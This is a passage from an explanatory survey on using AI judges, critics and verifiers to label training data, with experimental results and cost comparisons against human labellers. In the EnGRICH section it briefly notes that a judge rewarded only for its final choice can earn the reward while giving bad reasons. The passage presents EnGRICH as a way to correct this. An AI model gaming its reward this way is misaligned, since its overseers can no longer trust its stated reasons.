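Lee and colleagues also tried a judge as small as the model it trained. People preferred the resulting summaries to the baseline's 68 per cent of the time, although the judge often ignored the content, choosing the same position in 56 per cent of pairs after the order was reversed. In a further experiment on helpful answers, the same model was both the judge and the starting point for training, and its scores were the reward. People preferred the trained model's answers 66 per cent of the time. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), AI feedback has since expanded from preferences between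 pairs to rewards based on rubrics.

A stronger judge does not always give better labels. In the ICM experiments, GPT-4o labelled each claim ten times, and the majority verdict became the label. Llama models trained on those labels did worse on every test than those trained on ICM's labels. But GPT-4o judged each claim without seeing the labels of other claims, which ICM uses, so the result does not show that GPT-4o had less knowledge.

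### Critiques from a weaker model

A critic may be useful even if it could not have solved the problem itself. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a weak model commented on a stronger model's answer, and the stronger model then revised its answer. The comment only had to suggest a useful direction, such as checking a missing condition.

The 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 improved from 61.6 to 72.1 per cent on IFEval when given critiques from a 3.8-billion-parameter version of Phi-4, but only from 50.5 to 52.0 per cent on GPQA Diamond. In another pairing, the weaker model solved 40 per cent of 60 AIME problems by itself. Its critiques raised the stronger model's score from 71.7 to 75.0 per cent, a gain of two problems.

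Some of the benefit probably comes simply from revising. The researchers looked for critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one and reused them on other answers to the same question. The table gives the share of questions that the strong model answered correctly at least once in 16 attempts.

| Test | No critique | Ordinary weak critiques | Misleading critique, reused |
|---|---|---|---|
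| GPQA Diamond | 83.8% | 90.4% | 83.3% |
| IFEval | 77.8% | 90.8% | 88.0% |

On IFEval, even misleading critiques left the model far ahead of its score without critiques. On GPQA Diamond, they removed the entire benefit.

Jin and colleagues therefore filtered the critiques before training on them, keeping a critique only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct. They then trained the strong model to respond without the critique as it would have responded with it. Its IFEval score rose from 61.6 to 68.7 per cent. On 121 held-out science questions from GPQA, its score rose from 38.2 to a peak of 42.7 per cent, but fell back to 39.3 per cent by the end of training.

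The correctness filter relies on ground truth from outside both models, so the training results don't show that a weak critic would be enough in a field where nobody can check the revised answers.

### A verifier trained with reference solutions

A model that misses an error in its own answer may find it when it can compare the answer with a correct solution. In the coat example, a judge that sees the $75 solution can notice that the rise applies to $60. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, turned this into a training method:

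1. The generator, Qwen3-8B, answers problems that have reference solutions.
2. One copy of the model, the student, critiques each answer without seeing the reference.
3. Another copy, the teacher, sees the reference. At each token of the student's critique, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. The student also earns a reward when its verdict is correct.

DeepSeek needed mathematicians to grade proofs and rate critiques before it could automate grading. The method described here uses reference solutions instead of these human labels, and the finished verifier works without the solutions.

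To test the verifier, the researchers had the generator revise rejected answers for up to 20 rounds. They chose problems that Qwen3-8B solved in fewer than 20 per cent of attempts ("hard") or never solved in 32 attempts ("hardest"). The table gives the percentage of correct final answers.

| Model and verifier | Hard mathematics | Hard science | Hardest science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained self-verification | 20.6 | 11.4 | 2.1 |
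| Qwen3-8B, trained verifier | 27.4 | 42.4 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, no verification | 17.8 | 25.1 | 8.9 |

In science, the generator alone scored 11.5 and 1.5 per cent, and untrained self-verification made almost no difference. With the trained verifier, the generator was more accurate than a model four times its size. When the two verifiers accepted the same share of answers, the trained one's precision was three to five times higher. The untrained verifier's scores rose from round to round while accuracy stagnated.

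The improvement came from better critiques as well as better verdicts. When the researchers replaced all verdicts with correct ones, the untrained model's critiques raised accuracy on hard mathematics by 5.2 points compared with only saying that the answer seemed wrong. The trained verifier's critiques added another 3.2 points.

Wu and Raghunathan then used the verifier to train the generator, which had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning. The generator revised its answers in response to critiques and earned a reward if the final answer matched the known one. The table gives its average accuracy on the two sets of mathematics problems.

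| Training | First answer | After 20 rounds of revision |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| With its own untrained critiques | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| With the trained verifier's critiques | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Most of the improvement in first answers came from practice with critiques, even critiques from an untrained critic. This favours self-critique, but the reward still depended on known answers, so a critique that led the generator to a wrong answer received no reward.

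### What human critiques still add

Like DeepSeek's first verifier, a judge rewarded only for its choice between two answers can earn the reward even when its reasons are bad. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used human critiques to correct this. Its training set had 60,000 pairs of answers with preference labels, and 12,000 of those pairs also had a human critique.

From these critiques, an auxiliary model learns to list the key points that a good critique of a given pair should make. It then applies this to the 48,000 pairs without human critiques. A second auxiliary model marks each point as covered correctly (m points), missing (u) or misstated (e). The judge's critique gets the score

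2m / (2m + u + 2e)

If a critique covers two points correctly, omits one and misstates one, it scores 4/7, or 0.57. The judge receives this score as a bonus only when it also chooses the right answer. The table gives average accuracy on seven judging tests.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Imitating the human critiques | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| Preference labels only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
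| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

Imitating the critiques made the smaller judge worse, so their value depended on how the researchers used them. When the researchers removed the bonus from the Gemma judge's training, GPT-5.5 graded the critiques as unreliable for 25.8 per cent of the judge's correct choices, up from 17.1 per cent with the bonus.

Models trained with better judges also performed better. After training with the EnGRICH judge, a small Qwen3 model followed all the instructions in 87.1 per cent of IFEval prompts, up from 84.8 per cent. Training it instead with a judge that had learned only from preference labels lowered the score slightly, to 83.7 per cent.

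The judge improved steadily as Li and colleagues increased the number of human critiques from zero to 12,000 while keeping all the preference labels. But some of this information came from Qwen3.7-Max, a much stronger model than either judge, which converted the critiques into key points and prepared the examples of marking.

### The price of a label

Human labels cost from a few cents to many dollars each, depending on who provides them. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), crowd workers earned £9 (about $12) an hour for deciding whether TikTok comments were hateful. Each of their labels cost 8.3 cents, while a label from GPT-5.2 cost 0.1 cents. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* puts the average pay for training AI at $31 an hour. Experts contracted through Mercor earn an average of $90 an hour, and Fortune (2026) found job advertisements there offering from $10 an hour for bilingual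 experts to $150 for finance experts.

Discarded work raises the price of human labels too. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowd workers cost 41 cents per example, but 93 cents per usable example after the researchers excluded unreliable workers. Carefully recruited students were cheaper than that, at 69 cents.

Estimates of how much money model labeling saves need checking. *A Hybrid Framework for Song Lyric Annotation Based on Human-LLM Alignment* (2026) compares less than A$75 in model fees with A$87,500 for people to label about 42,000 lines. At the stated speed of 120 lines an hour and pay of A$25 an hour, three annotators per line would cost only A$26,250, which is still hundreds of times the model fees.

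Model prices vary even more than human pay. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) lists prices from $0.00002 to $0.28 per prediction. For a 10,000-token request, *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates a cost of at most $0.0025 with a self-hosted model and about $0.36 with GPT-5.2 Pro.

### The cost of an accepted example

A single verdict is cheap, but strict self-verification needs many. Lee and Liang use up to 168 calls per question, and the questions without an accepted answer cost money too. The table combines these call counts with the prices above, under three assumptions:

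- Each call uses 10,000 tokens.
- Half of the questions produce an accepted answer.
- An expert at $90 an hour audits 300 of 15,000 accepted examples, at half an hour each. This costs $13,500, or $0.90 per accepted example.

| Checker | Cost per question | Cost per accepted example | Including audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-hosted model, 168 calls | $0.42 | $0.84 | $1.74 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, 13 calls | $4.68 | $9.36 | $10.26 |
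| GPT-5.2 Pro, 168 calls | $60.48 | $120.96 | $121.86 |
| Expert, checking one answer per question | $45.00 | $90.00 | $90.00 |

With the self-hosted model, the audit costs more than all the generation and checking. With GPT-5.2 Pro and the full set of calls, self-verification costs more than an expert. The two would cost the same if each call cost about 27 cents. Stopping after the first negative verdict would lower the model's cost, but long reasoning would raise it, because 10,000 output tokens from GPT-5.2 Pro cost $1.68. Expert review would cost less if the model's critiques made it faster.

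Crowd workers are much cheaper than experts, but their prices here are for short, simple judgments, such as 93 cents to label a pronoun. These prices can't be used to estimate the cost of checking a proof.

The audit measures the error rate but leaves most of the errors in place. If it found a precision of 80 per cent, each correct example from the self-hosted model would cost $2.18, and about 3,000 of the 15,000 answers would still be wrong.
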